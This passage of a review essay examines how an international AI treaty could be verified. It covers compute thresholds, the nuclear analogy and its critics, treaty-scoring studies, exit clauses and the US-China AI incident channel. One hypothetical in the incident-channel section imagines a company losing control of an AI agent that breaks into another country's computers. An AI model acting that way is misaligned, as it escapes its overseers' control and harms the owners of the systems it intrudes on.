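| How many chips there are, and where | Shows whether a country could carry out a large run | How quickly it could mobilise computing power |
| How the chips are connected | Shows whether they could work on one model | Bottlenecks |
| When the chips are busy | Exposes unexplained work | Breakdowns, and the timing of a laboratory's experiments |
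| The training job itself | Shows whether the declaration is genuine | Valuable methods, or secret government work |

An agreement is possible only if the least access that satisfies the monitoring side (A) is no greater than the most access the host can tolerate (B). Better analysis lowers A, because inspectors can learn more about compliance from each record, but it also lowers B, because a rival can extract more secrets from the same record. If B falls faster than A, better analysis makes an agreement harder to reach. The host must also consider what could be extracted with future software from the records it hands over today.

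Daley expects domestic politics to make this worse. When a host restricts access, some doubt remains, and opponents can use it to demand stricter checks. Those checks require more access, which brings back the fear of spying. American opponents of a complete test ban made a similar argument about hiding explosions in underground cavities. Hiding them was possible, but the opponents could always assume the conditions that made cheating easiest.

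This shows that better monitoring could backfire, but not that it usually will. New START's counts of covered warheads show that engineers can sometimes separate the fact inspectors need from the secret. Daley wants the same for AI, and calls it "filterability". He says the host should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He mentions recent work that reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but says nobody has shown it would work against a hostile state.

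The threshold would also weaken over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount they need halves every year, then after three years a developer could stay just below a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations and train a model that would originally have taken about 8 × 10^26. To keep covering the same capability, the parties would have to cut the threshold to 1.25 × 10^25. With the chips in the earlier example, a 90-day run at the threshold would then need about 4,000 chips instead of 32,000. Inspectors would have to cover many more data centres, because a cheater could use a much smaller one.

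A lower threshold would not catch every increase in capability, because some models can do new things without a new training run if they compute for longer before answering. Daley therefore regards training computation as a useful warning sign for the near future and expects the parties to change what they monitor.

An undeclared training run would also have to be detected before it ended, because the developer could copy the model afterwards. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties agreed in advance. He suggests running joint technical tests before any treaty talks, as the Group of Scientific Experts did for the test ban, but in cycles much shorter than that group's two decades.

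### Is the nuclear comparison sound?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, along with the usual criticisms of doing so. One criticism is that software is much easier to copy than a bomb. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, McNamara (2024) accepts that other countries could reproduce many AI technologies once someone had paid for the original research, but points out that governments could track training chips as they track uranium. Tracking chips answers the objection while a model is in training. Afterwards, inspectors could monitor the data centre where the weights are kept, but no treaty could recall weights that a developer had published.

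Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that inspections and ceilings can't work for AI because there is nothing useful to count. One model can draft a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help design a protein on the same day, with "no inspectable change in inventory". They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of their paper containing this argument, after a conversation with one of them.

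A treaty could count chips and computing time instead of abilities. Dodge and Hochberg reject this too, yet they want strict export controls on the same chips and on remote access to them. Officials could not enforce those controls without finding out who has the chips. Their best evidence is about smuggling. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted chips. Such cases give good reason to doubt that a register of chips would be complete, but they are equally a problem for export controls.

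In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that inspectors under the INF Treaty could distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one by measuring its neutrons, but no comparable measurement can show, to every expert's satisfaction, that an AI model will not do harm. Baker and colleagues similarly acknowledge that verifying a limit on computation does not prove that the limit makes anyone safer. A treaty could provide for verifying the limit now and leave the question of safety to research, but then it should not promise safety.

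Private companies also own most of the technology behind advanced AI, whereas governments built nuclear weapons. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that leading laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for inspecting private industry, but chemical manufacturers had commercial reasons to support it, and AI companies may not. Recruiting inspectors would be harder too. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, write that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn perhaps $500,000 to $3 million.

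Fujimoto and Benz add that AI could change substantially while diplomats were still negotiating. Baker's incomplete system and Daley's short cycles of testing are attempts to deal with this, but they would work only if the parties could easily update the technical rules. Under the comprehensive test ban, one negative vote can block a new monitoring technology. An AI treaty with that rule might be out of date before it entered into force.

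The political objection is the strongest. Dodge and Hochberg believe that China is behind and would use a treaty to slow the United States down, then cheat while American law made American companies comply. Verification is meant to expose such cheating, but it can't give the leading country a reason to join. China, for its part, would not want a treaty that preserved the American lead. According to research cited by Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it believed the plan would lock in American dominance.

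Hatz defends the comparison on modest grounds, arguing that nuclear history provides concepts and warnings and shows that governments have seriously considered radical proposals before. Hatz adds that even learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. These are good reasons to study the old treaties, but they do not show that any particular provision would work.

### Counting the provisions of old treaties

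Two studies from a workshop at Uppsala University in April 2026 looked for patterns across many treaties. About 60 arms control specialists and students worked with the university's databases for two days, so the results are preliminary.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties did the inspecting themselves in about 95 per cent of cases, and an international institution did it in 4.9 per cent. In multilateral treaties, an institution did it in 47.4 per cent of cases. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and sensor networks, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

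The tenfold difference in the use of institutions rests on very few cases, because 4.9 per cent of fewer than 99 provisions is at most four. Several provisions may also come from the same treaty, so they may not be independent evidence. But the pattern makes sense, because it would be impractical for a hundred governments to all inspect one another.

The study found rules against interfering with other countries' satellites and sensors only in bilateral treaties, and suggests that such a rule would be new in a multilateral treaty. However, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is multilateral, already contains such a rule, although it is not in force.

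Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that would continuously monitor power use, chip exports and cloud services. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. This would avoid the reluctance that has left the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections unused. The parties would still have to agree on what counts as unusual, and too many false alarms could discredit the inspectors.

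Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. They combined six factors, including how many checks an agreement has, how much access inspectors get and whether inspections happen automatically. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with large exceptions:

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
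| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty, on observation flights | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |

Wan and colleagues chose the weights themselves, although an online tool lets readers change them. They report scores to two decimal places, which is more precision than the method can support. Oddly, at the bottom of the table, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, scores higher than the Antarctic Treaty, which lets observers go anywhere at any time. The scores reflect the treaties' written terms, so New START ranks second even though its inspections stopped in 2020.

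They attribute the highest scores mainly to politics, because the United States and the Soviet Union could each demand strict checks from the other. They think reporting duties and agreed triggers are more realistic for AI than deep access to training data and systems. This fits the nuclear history, but the invented scoring system adds little independent support.

### How an agreement would end

Most proposals for limiting AI assume that the limits would eventually loosen. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in nine treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None set specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit terms mostly dealt with a single country that wanted to leave.

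Finke considers a cap on training computation that the parties could raise in stages. The conditions for raising it should reflect the real risk, be easy to verify, respect national sovereignty and have worked before. These aims conflict. For example, a fixed expiry date is very easy to verify, but it arrives whether or not AI has become safer.

Finke recommends setting up a new organisation at the start and keeping the limits for a fixed period. The organisation would then specify the conditions for developing AI safely. One danger is that companies would prepare during this period and race ahead when it ended. The superpowers similarly used the time before the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976 to test large warheads.

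A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice, compared with three months in the 1963 test ban. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a major AI data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started to build one, a member could leave in time to keep its lead. But a member that already had a large data centre could start training the day its notice expired, so the other parties would have only those four months to persuade it to stay or to prepare their response.

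### The US-China incident channel

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for binding limits and suggest starting with measures that build confidence. The United States and China have begun to do this. On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). He had raised it with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The proposal did not cover American controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc 2026).

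On 25 September, at the end of President Xi's state visit, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They are almost identical, but the American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses the usual term.

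By mid-November, the United States and China were still preparing the alert channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that neither government had promised to slow down.

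Earlier notification agreements settled five practical questions, most of which remain open here:

| Question | An earlier answer | What is public about the AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a message? | Any launch of a long-range ballistic missile (1988) | A "serious" incident involving either country's models; no definition |
| How soon must it arrive? | At least 24 hours before launch (1988); "forthwith" after a nuclear accident (1986) | Promptly; no time limit |
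| What must it contain? | Date, launch area and impact area (1988) | Nothing |
| Who receives it? | Risk reduction centres (1987); the IAEA and national contact points (1986) | The other government; no named office |
| What happens next? | Updates and answers to questions (1986); an annual review (1972) | A separate dialogue; nothing about the response to an alert |

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at once that it was unclear what would trigger an alert or what an alert would contain. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. They may have agreed on more in private.

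The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). This understanding is separate from the incident channel and does not define what the channel is for.

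A channel with a vague trigger can still be useful. The 1963 hotline agreement never defined an emergency, but the leaders who used the hotline could decide for themselves what was urgent. Officials running an alert system, however, need to know when to send a message, perhaps at night and with incomplete facts. If a company lost control of an AI agent and it broke into Chinese computers, an American official might hesitate to report it because that would admit fault. A rule based on the effect, such as one that requires a report whenever an uncontrolled AI system reaches computers in the other country, would leave less room for delay.

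In most of the nuclear cases, the government or one of its agencies ran the missile, satellite or reactor. An AI company would probably discover an incident before its government did, so a deadline for Washington and Beijing to notify each other would have little effect unless each country also required its companies to report incidents quickly.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the United States and China need to establish regular contact before a crisis. In 2023, China refused a call from the American defence secretary even though the equipment was working. Frequent test messages and a fixed annual meeting would at least make such a refusal harder to present as routine.

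Alerts raise Coe and Vaynman's problem again, because describing what a model did may reveal its capabilities. The 1988 agreement handled a similar problem by letting countries report only the general area of a submarine missile launch. An AI alert could likewise describe the affected computers and the protective steps to take without explaining how the model works.
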